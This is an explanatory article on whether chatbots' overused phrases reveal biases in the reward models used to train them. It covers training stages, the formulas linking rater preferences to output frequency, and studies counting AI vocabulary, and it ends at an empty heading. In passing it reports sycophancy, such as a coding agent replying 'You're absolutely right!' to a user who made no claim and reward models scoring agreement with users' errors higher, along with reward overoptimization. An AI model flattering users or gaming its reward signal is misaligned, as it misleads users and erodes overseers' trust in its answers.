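# Chatbot catchphrases as evidence about reward model biases

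## How chatbots are trained, and what a catchphrase might reveal

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have recognizable verbal habits. The verb "delve" was one of the first to become famous. Another habit is the sentence pattern "it's not just X, it's Y". For a while ChatGPT also kept using goblins in its metaphors, which OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces to a reward for playful style. A catchphrase here is a word, phrase or sentence pattern that a chatbot uses far more often than it appears in a stated baseline, usually human text.

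Chatbot catchphrases spread and change over time. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found that "it's not just X, it's Y" appears on the web nearly three times as often as in 2023, though it is still fairly rare. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study by the marketing firm Graphite, compared 90,000 articles by nine models with 10,000 human articles on the same topics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used the old giveaways, such as "delve", less often than people do, but it used "rather than", "not just" and similar corrections about 12 times as often.

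A common explanation for chatbot catchphrases is that the reward model, which scores answers during training, gives slightly higher scores to answers that contain them. Training may then turn this small bias into a habit. The leading companies keep their reward models private, but anyone can count words in a chatbot's answers, so a reliable way to infer a reward model's biases from overused phrases would be useful. Whether this inference is sound depends on how chatbots learn to write.

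### The stages of training

Take an invented prompt: a user asks why the leaves on a tomato plant are turning yellow.

A developer first trains a neural network on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, adjusting the network until it predicts well what comes next. The result is a base model, which may answer the tomato question or continue with a second gardener's complaint about the same problem, since either could plausibly come next on a gardening forum. When a prompt resembles a gardening column, the model tends to produce phrases that are common in gardening columns.

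Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns the base model into one that reliably answers. The developer collects example answers and trains the model to imitate them. According to Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, OpenAI's InstructGPT recipe, the standard one when ChatGPT came out, used about 10,000 examples, most of them written by people. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, uses about a million, and other models wrote most of those. If one example answer about roses begins "Pruning isn't just maintenance, it's a conversation with the plant," the model may learn to open answers about tomatoes the same way. It would have learned this before any reward model was involved.

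The developer next collects preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The developer has the SFT model answer the tomato question twice. The first answer attributes the problem to overwatering and recommends letting the soil dry out. The second opens with "Yellow leaves aren't just a cosmetic problem, they're a signal," gives the same advice, and adds that a nitrogen shortage can also turn leaves yellow. A rater, who may be a person or another language model, picks the second answer, perhaps only because it mentions nitrogen. The record usually contains the prompt and the two marked answers, but not the reason for the choice.

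The developer now trains a reward model on many thousands of such pairs to give any answer a score that stands in for a rater's judgment. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method. If the second answer scores d higher than the first, the predicted probability that a rater will choose it is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). This is about 62% when d is 0.5 and 50% when d is zero. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. From the tomato pair alone, the reward model could learn to reward the nitrogen, the "aren't just" opening, the extra length, or any other difference between the answers. Over many pairs, it learns to reward whatever tends to accompany chosen answers. If raters like fuller answers, and fuller answers happen to contain "isn't just" more often, the model can learn to reward the phrase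 somewhat too.

In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The algorithm also subtracts a penalty when the chatbot strays from the reference model, normally the SFT model it started from. The lighter this penalty, the further the chatbot can move from its old style to raise its score. As Lambert explains, the score applies to an answer as a whole. If tomato answers that open with "aren't just" score a little higher on average, the opening becomes more probable along with the rest of the answer, and under a light penalty even a small scoring advantage can make the opening much more common.

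Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the chatbot on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model. It makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected answer less so, again with the reference model as the anchor. In the tomato case, it raises the probability of the whole second answer, including the opening. If a chatbot trained this way has a catchphrase, the favor for it would lie in the preference data and in the implicit score, found by comparing the trained chatbot's probabilities with the reference model's, rather than in a separate reward model. Both methods are forms of preference optimization, which means any training that makes preferred answers more likely.

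Recent training recipes are more complicated than this sequence. Many add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the score comes from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. Some developers also train several specialist models and then train one final model to imitate them. Lambert counts nine specialists behind Kimi K3 and more than ten behind NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. A model can therefore pick up a phrase by imitating another model that learned it from a reward model.

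### From a phrase to a bias in five steps

A reward model bias is a tendency to score answers higher for a feature that does not make them better. To get from a catchphrase to such a bias, one has to establish five things:

1. The chatbot overuses the phrase.
2. The overuse appears in preference optimization.
3. The reward signal scores the phrase higher.
4. The higher score causes the overuse.
5. The phrase does not make answers better.

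A chatbot's public answers are direct evidence that it overuses a catchphrase, but of little else. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a paper on "not X, but Y", attributes that pattern to preference tuning but concedes that this is an inference, because its measurements don't compare a base model with a finished one.

The phrase "rather than" is a good test case because Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, looked for several of the links at once. To measure overuse against human text on the same subjects, they had language models write research papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol used "rather than" 1.98 times per 1,000 words, compared with 0.11 in the original 2019 papers, an overuse ratio (the model's rate divided by the baseline rate) of 18. With source papers from 2026, the rates were 2.24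 and 1.06, a ratio of about two. Many of the 2026 papers were probably written with a chatbot's help, so the smaller ratio reflects a change in the baseline more than a change in the model's writing.

It is harder to establish when in training the habit appeared, because that requires checkpoints, copies of the model that the developer saved before and after preference optimization. Zamaraeva and colleagues ran three checkpoints of the open model Tülu 3 8B and found "rather than" rare in all of them, and no more common in the final model than after SFT. This is some evidence against the idea that preference optimization always produces the phrase. We can infer little from it about GPT-6-sol, since Tülu 3 never had the habit. Checkpoints of a model that does have it would be more informative.

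The best evidence about the score itself comes from minimal pairs, which are two texts that differ, as nearly as possible, only in the feature being tested. Comparing chosen with rejected answers gives weaker evidence because of the nitrogen problem. Zamaraeva and colleagues took sentences containing a "rather than" clause, replaced the clause with one of equal length that drew no contrast, and gave both versions to four open reward models. Each reward model scored the original higher in roughly 70% of cases. However, the swap also changes the sentence's content, so the higher scores may be due to what the clause said. There is also no sign that these four reward models were used to train GPT-6-sol.

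A reward model may score a phrase highly without having caused the chatbot to overuse it, since the chatbot may have already learned the phrase from its example answers. Establishing the cause requires comparing two training runs that are alike except that the reward favors the phrase in only one of them. Without that comparison, researchers can sometimes observe a score and a phrase's frequency changing together. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a run in which the reward model had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. The chatbot began apologizing persistently, and training collapsed. This shows that a reward model's bias can produce a verbal habit, but a run that ends in collapse is a poor guide to how much of a mild habit such a bias explains.

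That leaves quality, which has to be judged independently of the reward model, for example by readers who do not know where a text came from. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested whether reward models and LLM judges (language models that developers prompt to compare or grade answers) favor surface features. It found miscalibration rates above 50% for vagueness and for jargon. The evidence on "rather than" is less clear-cut. In a study by Zamaraeva and colleagues, two of the researchers judged sentences without knowing their source and found only 11.5% and 8.3% of the uses in 2026 papers annoying. But a 2026 paper contains about eight uses on average, and the study estimates that around half of such papers contain at least one that annoys a given annotator. A rater who compares two short answers does not see this repetition. A phrase can be harmless or even helpful in each answer and still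 become tiresome when a chatbot uses it habitually. In that case, the catchphrase would not be evidence of a reward model bias in the strict sense.

### Rival explanations

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, drew up a list of possible causes for the overuse of single words, and stressed that several may act together. For catchphrases in general, these are the main alternatives to a reward model bias:

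- The base model may have met the phrase often in its reading, which for newer models includes chatbot prose: Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on 10% of webpages in a July 2026 sample.
- The example answers in SFT may contain the phrase.
- The developer may have trained the chatbot on text from another model that already had the habit.
- Training may reduce the variety of a chatbot's answers in general, so that whatever was already common crowds out the alternatives.
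- The product's standing instructions to the model may call for a style that brings the phrase along, as a request for playful language might.
- The phrase may make answers better, in which case the reward model is right to favor it.

Chatbот catchphrases may come from the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 language models prompts such as "Name a tree" and measured how far they converged on the same answers. In three training pipelines with public checkpoints, SFT was the largest single step toward the common answers, and later stages changed little. Naming a tree is different from choosing a phrase, but the result makes it risky to assume that a shared habit comes from preference optimization.

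A general loss of variety explains catchphrases less well than it first appears to. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed two versions of the open model Olmo 3 through training. The Think version, whose example answers came from two other models, lost 62% of the base model's variety of meaning in SFT and another 4 points in DPO. The Instruct version, whose examples came from more sources, lost 38% in SFT and 23 points in DPO. The two are not fully independent, since Instruct began from Think's SFT checkpoint, but the stage at which variety disappears seems to depend on the data. Variety of wording held steady or rose while variety of meaning fell. The models were giving much the same answer in different words, which is close to the opposite of a catchphrase, although a phrase could still recur from one prompt to the next.

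The same experiment gives some evidence that quality really improved. Both finished versions wrote more formulaic stories than the base model and beat it in more than 97% of comparisons. But the judge was also a language model, and it may have the same preferences.

Copied text may carry a reward model bias from somewhere else. The inference would then be right that the bias exists but wrong about which company's reward model has it. Druck found that 65% of the catchphrases in the Graphite study belonged to only one of the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, which gives some reason to think that copying between companies is not the full explanation. If all three had learned from the same web text, or from one another's, one would expect more overlap. The figure suggests that much of the cause lies in each company's own training, but a company's example answers could produce that pattern as easily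 as its reward model could.

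## How a slight preference can become a habit

Two formulas quantify how training can turn a slight preference into a habit. One links raters' choices to rewards, and the other links rewards to the chatbot's output probabilities. Together they predict how much more often a chatbot will use a phrase that raters slightly prefer. They can also be used in reverse to estimate the preference from the phrase's frequency.

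### From choices to probabilities

The formula that turned score differences into percentages in the tomato example, 1/(1 + e^(−d)), is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. It depends only on d, the difference between two answers' rewards. If raters choose answer A over answer B with probability p, then d is ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds. The choices don't determine the absolute level of the rewards. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the chatbot that training should produce.

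The second formula comes from the goal of reinforcement learning with a penalty. The developer wants the chatbot to maximize the average, over the answers it writes, of

reward − β × ln(p / p_ref)

Here p is the chatbot's probability of giving the answer, p_ref is the reference model's, and β is the weight of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

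At the optimum, this quantity must be the same for every answer to a given prompt. If it were higher for one answer than for another, moving a little probability from the second to the first would raise the average. Solving for p gives

p = p_ref × exp(reward/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Training thus multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales.

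DPO is designed to reach the same solution. Rafailov and colleagues solve the last formula for the reward and substitute it into the Bradley–Terry model. Z cancels because it is the same for both answers in a pair, so the resulting formula predicts the raters' choices using only the chatbot's and the reference model's probabilities. DPO adjusts the chatbot to make these predictions fit the recorded choices.

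### A worked example

Suppose raters compare pairs of answers that differ only in whether they contain a certain phrase, and they choose the answer with the phrase 52 times in 100. The odds are 52/48, or about 1.083. A reward model that fits these choices exactly scores the answer with the phrase higher by ln(1.083), or about 0.08.

If β is 0.05, the probability of the answer with the phrase, relative to its twin's, rises by a factor of exp(0.08/0.05) = exp(1.6), or about five. With β at 0.1, the factor is exp(0.8), or about 2.2. If the phrase adds the same 0.08 to the reward wherever it appears, its overall odds rise by the same factor. A phrase in 5% of the reference model's answers has odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by five gives odds of 5 to 19, so the phrase then appears in about 21% of answers. With β at 0.1, it appears in about 10%.

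The result is very sensitive to both numbers:

| Times raters choose the phrase, in 100 | Reward gap | Odds multiplied by, at β = 0.1 | At β = 0.05 | At β = 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51 | 0.04 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 7.4 |
| 52 | 0.08 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 55 |
| 53 | 0.12 | 3.3 | 11 | 406 |
| 55 | 0.20 | 7.4 | 55 | about 23,000 |

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used the smallest β in the table to train a small Llama model in *Reward Bias Substitution*. As β shrinks further, nearly all the probability goes to the few highest-scoring answers. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* describes this concentration as a property of the objective itself under common settings. At β = 1, the multiplier equals the raters' odds, so a reference model that used the phrase half the time would end at 52%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*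 (2024) treats matching the raters' proportions as the ideal and shows that training misses it when the reference model already favors one answer.

A 52% preference for a phrase can arise when a fifth of raters choose it 60 times in 100 and the rest are indifferent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, do similar arithmetic for the possibility that raters under strain judge differently. In their example, 20% of the ratings shift by 15 percentage points, which moves the overall preference from 50% to 53%. They call their numbers illustrative and note that the size of the effect in real systems has not been measured.

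The direction of the effect is better supported. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They used questions in which the user pushes a wrong answer, and had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then drew several answers from a chatbot and kept the one with the highest score. The more answers they drew, the more often the chosen answer agreed with the user on those questions, and the less often it did on the others. Because this method selects among finished answers and involves no training, it tests the direction of the predicted effect but provides little evidence about the fivefold figure.

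### Overoptimization

More generally, optimizing too hard against an imperfect reward model eventually makes answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) called this overoptimization and measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a large reward model in place of human raters, because human ratings are expensive. The study trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices, then optimized chatbots against them. As optimization continued, the smaller models' scores for the chatbots' answers kept rising, while the large model's scores rose at first and later fell. More preference data reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the smaller models did little better than chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar rise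 and fall for DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality.

Training a reward model on more comparisons helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a much larger reward model. They found that the KL divergence a developer can usefully allow grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in comparisons adds only about 2.3 nats.

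A catchphrase could be a small, visible case of overoptimization, where using the phrase more raises the reward model's score without improving quality. But these experiments tracked overall scores and did not count phrases, so they make the mechanism plausible without showing that it caused any particular habit.

### From overuse back to reward

The formal case for reading catchphrases as evidence comes from running the second formula backwards. For a phrase that earns the same advantage in every answer,

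reward gap = β × ln(odds after training / odds before training)

Suppose a phrase appears in 1% of the reference model's answers and 10% of the finished chatbot's. Its odds have risen elevenfold, from 1/99 to 1/9. If β is 0.05, the reward gap is 0.05 × ln(11), or about 0.12, which corresponds to raters choosing the phrase 53 times in 100. So a conspicuous habit may come from a very small bias. An outsider who knew only that β was between 0.02 and 0.1 would put the preference somewhere between 51% and 56%.

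Shapira and colleagues ask how much a developer would have to deduct from the score of every answer with an unwanted feature to stop training from making the feature more common. At the optimum, the deduction is the same quantity, β times the logarithm of the rise in odds. The inversion therefore gives the size of the correction even where its explanation of why the phrase spread is wrong.

The formula describes the best possible chatbot under the objective, but training may stop short of that optimum. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, only approximates it, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. If the developer stops early, the phrase has usually risen less than the formula predicts, so inverting the formula underestimates the gap.

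Some developers drop the penalty. Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like stopping training early and set it to zero in most of their runs. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports that a β of 0.001 pulled a reasoning model back toward its reference in the second stage of training and stalled its progress on competition mathematics, so the developers used zero for the released models. According to the formula, a weight that small should hardly restrain the model, which is a good reason not to plug a developer's published β straight into the formula. With β at zero, the inversion returns a gap of zero however common the phrase has become.

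Without a penalty, a phrase may become a habit even if it earns no more reward than its rivals. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) analyzes an idealized learner that picks from a fixed set of outcomes. Training pushes each outcome up in proportion to its current probability times its advantage over the average. If two openings score equally well, and better than average, but the chatbot uses one in 30% of its answers and the other in 10%, the first gets three times the push and its lead grows. At the optimum of the penalized objective, the two openings would instead keep the relative odds they had in the reference model. It is uncertain how closely real training follows either picture, but the possibility weakens any inference from overuse alone that the reward model prefers a phrase.

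The formula requires the reference model's rate, which outsiders may not know. Overuse ratios usually compare a chatbot with human text instead. Suppose people use the phrase in 1% of answers, but SFT had already raised the chatbot's rate to 8%. Preference optimization then raised it only to 10%, and using 8% rather than 1% as the baseline lowers the estimated gap from 0.12 to about 0.01.

The reference model can also change during training. Lambert notes that it can be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests a method that resets it repeatedly. If every round reaches its optimum, the multipliers compound. Five rounds at β = 0.1 then have the same effect as one round at β = 0.02, and a 52% preference multiplies the odds by 55.

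The scale of the rewards matters as much as β. Lamparth and colleagues point out that doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. If a developer rescales the rewards before training, the inversion still gives a gap in the rescaled units, but we can no longer use the Bradley–Terry model to convert that gap into a percentage of raters.

**A phrase may become more common simply because it accompanies something else that earns reward.** Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes a feature more common whenever answers with the feature have a higher average of exp(reward/β) under the reference model than answers without it, even if the feature itself earns no reward.

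In a hypothetical case, half of the reference model's answers have a confident tone, and "aren't just" appears in 10% of the confident answers and 2% of the others. The reward model gives 0.12 for confidence and nothing for the phrase. With β at 0.05, training makes about 92% of answers confident, and the phrase rises from 6% to about 9%. The inversion then gives a gap of 0.02 for the phrase, even though the reward model gave it nothing. The error is limited because the phrase cannot rise above 10%, its rate among confident answers. A fivefold rise would be much harder to explain this way, unless the phrase occurred almost only in a rare kind of answer that training made common.

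Lamparth and colleagues argue that the ambiguity of the tomato pair can persist however many pairs a developer collects. They also show what can happen when a developer penalizes only one of several features that occur together. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a public reward model, with and without a deduction for length. The deduction made answers shorter, but also made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Without the deduction, confidence and accuracy did not change. The deduction made the model more confident although nobody had raised the reward for confidence, so a phrase that goes with a confident tone might have become more common too.

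### Why comparing pairs misses repetition

All these formulas assign a reward to one answer to one prompt, so the total over a thousand conversations is the sum of the separate rewards. The rater of the tomato answers saw "aren't just" once and judged only that use. If one use is mildly pleasant, the reward model learns a small bonus for it, and the chatbot can get that bonus in every conversation. Collecting more pairs would only measure the same small preference more precisely.

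Raters read many answers in a day, and some may tire of the phrase and start to mark it down. The reward model would then learn a lower score for every use, including the first, because its input doesn't include what the rater had read before. The KL penalty does depend on frequency, since it grows as the chatbot uses the phrase more than the reference model did. But the developer chooses the penalty's weight, which has no connection to how much repetition readers will tolerate.

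The overoptimization experiments share this limitation. The large reward model that Gao and colleagues used in place of humans also scored answers one at a time, so ending every answer with the same agreeable sentence would not have lowered a chatbot's scores for repetition.

Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that "rather than" became a habit in this way, though they call their evidence indirect. In a short answer, naming a stronger claim and declining to make it can look careful and honest. The construction becomes a problem only when it recurs throughout a whole paper. Raters can notice repetition within a single long text, so the argument is weaker for long texts than for separate conversations. However, the preference datasets the researchers examined consist of general assistant tasks, and the raters were not judging whole scientific papers.

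Developers can change the reward so that training takes frequency into account. Sinha and colleagues sample a group of answers to the same prompt and divide each answer's reward by the share of the group that reached the same outcome, so common outcomes are rewarded less. In a simple grid task with four equally good goals, ordinary training settled on one, while training with the adjusted reward found all four. To work on catchphrases, the method would have to count phrases across answers to different prompts.

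## Counting overused words and phrases

Overuse is the easiest of the five steps to document, but the results depend on which human text a researcher uses as the baseline and how much of it there is.

### Rates, ratios and baselines

Suppose a chatbot uses "crucial" 60 times in 200,000 words, and people writing on the same topics use it 45 times in 3 million. The chatbot's rate is 300 per million words and the human rate is 15, so the overuse ratio is 20.

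A different baseline can give a very different ratio. An article from McGill University reports about 1,622 em dashes per million words in OpenWebText, a large collection of webpages. In the Pew Research Center's sample of webpages from early 2023, the rate was 579. A chatbot that wrote 1,600 per million would have a ratio of about 1 against OpenWebText and 2.8 against the Pew sample.

Researchers therefore try to compare human and AI text of the same genre and on the same topic. For *How to spot AI writing* (2026), The Economist had four chatbots write versions of its articles from summaries, which gave it 1.2 million words of human and AI text to compare. It also compared the AI versions with journalism from CNN, the New York Times and the Washington Post, in case the supposed AI quirks merely reflected its house style.

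The ratio is also hard to estimate for rare phrases. If the chatbot uses a phrase six times in its 200,000 words and people never use it in their 3 million, the ratio is infinite. Adding one to each count, a common fix, brings it down to 105. With 30 million words of human text and still no uses, the same fix gives 1,050, so the figure mostly reflects how much human text the researcher collected. Finding a single human use hardly helps, because the true average for a sample of that size could still be anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6. A huge ratio for a rare phrase suggests that people hardly ever write it, but the exact number means little.

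Chance also produces false catchphrases when researchers compare many words. If they test 20,000 words at the usual 5% significance level, about 1,000 will seem overused or underused even if the chatbot and the humans use every word at the same underlying rate. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of words tested.

Standard tests also assume that each use of a word is independent of the others, but uses of the same word tend to cluster within a conversation. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, describe Claude Opus 5 using an odd phrase about a test being "verified red" four times in one coding conversation. To allow for this clustering, they calculated their margins of error by repeatedly redrawing whole conversations at random. With ten conversations per model, those margins can be wide.

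### Excess words in PubMed

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) based the best-known count, in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, on 15.1 million English-language abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, rather than on text they generated with a chatbot. For each of 26,657 words, they took the share of abstracts containing it in 2021 and 2022 and projected the trend to 2024. They left out 2023 because chatbots might already have affected it. To keep their estimates of excess use conservative, they never projected a decline.

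They then compared the actual share of 2024 abstracts containing each word, p, with the projected share, q. The ratio p/q helps detect overuse of rare words, and the gap p − q helps detect overuse of common ones. "Delves" had a ratio of 28 and "underscores" had a ratio of 13.8, while the more common word "potential" had a gap of 5.2 percentage points.

Kobak and colleagues set thresholds that most words in the years before COVID stayed well below, rather than testing each word for significance. In 2024, 454 words exceeded the thresholds, compared with 190 in 2021, the peak of the pandemic. The pandemic words were almost all about subject matter, such as "remdesivir". Of the 2024 words, 379 concerned style, and two-thirds of those were verbs. A new disease can explain why a drug's name suddenly appears more often, but it's hard to think of anything except chatbots that would make so many authors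 start writing "underscores" at once.

The researchers also used the gaps to estimate how many abstracts a chatbot had helped write. The share of abstracts containing at least one of 291 rarer style words was 13.6 percentage points higher than projected. For a separate set of ten common style words, it was 13.4 points higher. The researchers averaged the two figures and concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts.

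The ratio of 28 for "delves" is much lower than the chatbots' own overuse ratio, because most abstracts in the count may have had no chatbot's help. Suppose that a share s of abstracts went through a chatbot, that the word is R times as common in those, and that the rest stayed at the projected rate. Then

28 = s × R + (1 − s)

R is about 200 if s is 13.5% and about 90 if s is 30%. Since 13.5% is a lower bound, 200 is closer to an upper bound than to a best guess, but both figures are far above 28.

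*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) applies a related method to full papers and estimates that 89% of open-access biomedical papers contained excess chatbot vocabulary by the end of 2025. This figure isn't directly comparable to the earlier one for abstracts, because a full paper has many more passages that a chatbot could have helped write. But recent biomedical papers are clearly no longer a clean sample of human writing.

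### Catchphrases in current models

Druck's study for Graphite avoids that contamination. According to InternetUA's *Дослідники назвали нові слова й фрази, які можуть видавати текст, написаний ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the research, the 10,000 human texts date from before ChatGPT, and the models had to summarize and rewrite them. Some of the ratios are very large:

| Model | Habit | Times the human rate |
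| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | "less X, more Y" comparisons | 82 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | "this matters" | 116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | "dependable" | at least 23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | "may provide" and "can provide" | more than 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | intensifiers | 13 |

This industry study has a sensible design, but a model rewriting someone else's article may hedge more than it would in conversation. Also, if people wrote "this matters" only a handful of times in the 10,000 articles, a few more uses would change the figure of 116 considerably.

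Some habits are grammatical and don't show up in a list of phrases. Clark and colleagues collected casual chats, coding sessions and school essays from nine frontier or near-frontier models and five smaller ones. They counted features that make sentences harder to process, including:

- word pairs that never occur in a large reference collection
- nouns used as verbs, as in "calendar it"
- inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail"

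All nine larger models used rare word sequences and inanimate subjects of this kind more often than people did. However, the human baseline for these features was highly rated essays by American students in grades 6–12. Nobody asked the models to write like students, and a newspaper columnist might well use these features more often than the students did, too.

The researchers therefore added a comparison that needs no human writer. They machine-translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which roughly preserves the meaning but tends to replace unusual wording with common wording. If a feature becomes rarer after translation, the model could have made the same point without it. Rare word pairs became less common for almost all the larger models, as did inanimate subjects and nouns used as verbs, though less consistently. Translation also replaces unusual wording in human prose, so this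 comparison measures unusual phrasing more than it measures how models differ from people.

### Turnover between releases

Each developer's chatbots have their own habits. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU study shows large language models have distinctive styles* describes a program that could tell with 97% accuracy which of five chatbots had written a text. Fast Company Middle East lists some of the words that distinguished them: GPT-4o favored "utilize", DeepSeek "certainly" and Gemini "essentially". Such differences also appear when chatbots write about the same subject. In Scientific American, the linguist Karolina Rudnicka compared ChatGPT's and Gemini's texts about diabetes, using a measure on which a score of about 1 or less suggests a single author. A sample of ChatGPT's texts scored 0.92 against the rest of ChatGPT's and 1.49 against Gemini's.

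Habits also change from one release to the next, sometimes within months. The best-documented case is "You're absolutely right!" in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Claudialect* (Jadhav, 2026) traces the phrase's fame to a July 2025 bug report. Claude Code had asked whether to delete some code, the user typed "Yes please", and it replied "You're absolutely right!", although the user had made no claim. By early September someone was running a website that counted how often Claude said it.

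Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 29, 2025, and, according to Jadhav, announced that it had trained the model to be less sycophantic. By the new year, people were complaining about other phrases instead, though Jadhav says there is no proof that the release caused the change. Of all the catchphrases, this one may be the easiest to link to a possible rater preference, because Anthropic's researchers had found in 2023 that raters tended to prefer answers that agreed with them.

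"Load-bearing" became another overused word in 2026. One user counted 0.5 uses per 10,000 words in Claude Opus 4.6 and 12 in Opus 4.7, a 24-fold increase. A single user's count is weak evidence for the exact factor, but Jadhav also points to a bug report from April and a stream of similar complaints. Users banned the word in their instruction files but reported that it kept appearing, even in Opus 5. In September, *How do we know if writing is AI?* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) listed it among the current giveaways, along with "genuinely" and "smoking gun".

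InternetUA reports that Opus 5.5 uses 99% fewer em dashes by Graphite's estimate and 95% fewer by Arena.ai's. Clark and colleagues found that it scored lower than Opus 5 on their measures of difficulty in 19 of 21 comparisons, eight of them by a clear margin. Druck reported in an October update that its word choice was closer to human writing overall.

GPT-6 Astra uses em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT, and well-known AI catchphrases 29% less often, but its overall word choice has moved further from human writing. A developer can apparently remove the catchphrases without making the model's vocabulary more human.

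This turnover is further evidence that the causes lie largely in each model's own training, since web text changes too gradually to explain a word becoming 24 times as common in one company's next release. But a new release can bring new example answers, a new reward model, new product instructions and even a new base model, and outsiders rarely know which changed. A phrase's disappearance is even weaker evidence of its origin, because a developer who hears complaints can train against a phrase wherever it came from.

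### When people change too

An overuse ratio can also fall because people start using the word more. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) reports that researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development reviewed 740,249 hours of content and found words such as "delve" and "meticulous" becoming more common in everyday conversation. Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* describes the same change in conversational podcasts, which chatbots are unlikely to have scripted. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist who built a translator for Claude's technical style, admits to now describing things as "byte-identical".

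Others avoid the words. A writer at McGill University describes giving up long sentences and dashes after AI detectors began looking for such patterns. In the "crucial" example, if the chatbot's text stayed the same but people doubled their use of the word to 30 per million words, the ratio would fall from 20 to 10. Halving their use instead would raise it to 40.

Some authors may have picked up "crucial" from their reading, which also weakens the claim that 13.5% is a lower bound. Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate this from direct use of a chatbot, but they expect the effect to be much smaller and slower. Baselines from before ChatGPT avoid the problem, but they grow older each year and become less informative about whether a phrase would seem odd to a reader today.

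### Why counts leave the cause open

The same count usually fits several explanations. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) proposes that the em dash is a remnant of the large amounts of training text written in markdown, a simple notation for headings and lists. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that some open models write enough like Claude or GPT for a classifier to confuse them. Their developers may have trained them on Claude's or GPT's answers, but the paper notes that a dense style common to many recent models could also explain the resemblance.

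Clark and colleagues suggest that this dense style comes from a pressure to be brief. Verifiable rewards depend only on correctness, and a model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, so compressed phrasing may be an advantage. To test this, they trained a small Qwen model to turn event descriptions into English sentences. They checked automatically whether each sentence was correct, and in some runs they reduced the reward slightly for every additional token (a word or piece of a word).

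With the deduction and no KL penalty, every run produced a model that almost always preferred the shorter of two equivalent forms, such as "the book the professor wrote" over "the book that the professor wrote". The preference carried over to similar constructions absent from its training, but mostly not to unrelated ones. This proof of concept used a small model, but it shows how a verbal habit can develop without a rater or reward model.

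In the runs with neither a deduction nor a KL penalty, which differed only in their random seeds, the final preference for the shorter form ranged from 0% to 100%. Sinha and colleagues' analysis predicts this kind of drift between equally rewarded options. Some of the turnover in phrases between releases may therefore come from small random differences early in training.

Telling these causes apart requires checkpoints from different stages of training. *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* (2026) proposes one measure to identify overused words and another to estimate how much of the shift comes from learning human preferences. Clark and colleagues' data allow a rough comparison of this kind within the Olmo family. The unusual phrasing was slight in the base model, stronger in the Instruct version and strongest in the reasoning model, which suggests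 that it arises after base training. But the Instruct and reasoning models differ in both their example answers and their rewards, so the comparison can't show whether the examples or the rewards produced the habit.

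## Do human raters prefer the overused words?

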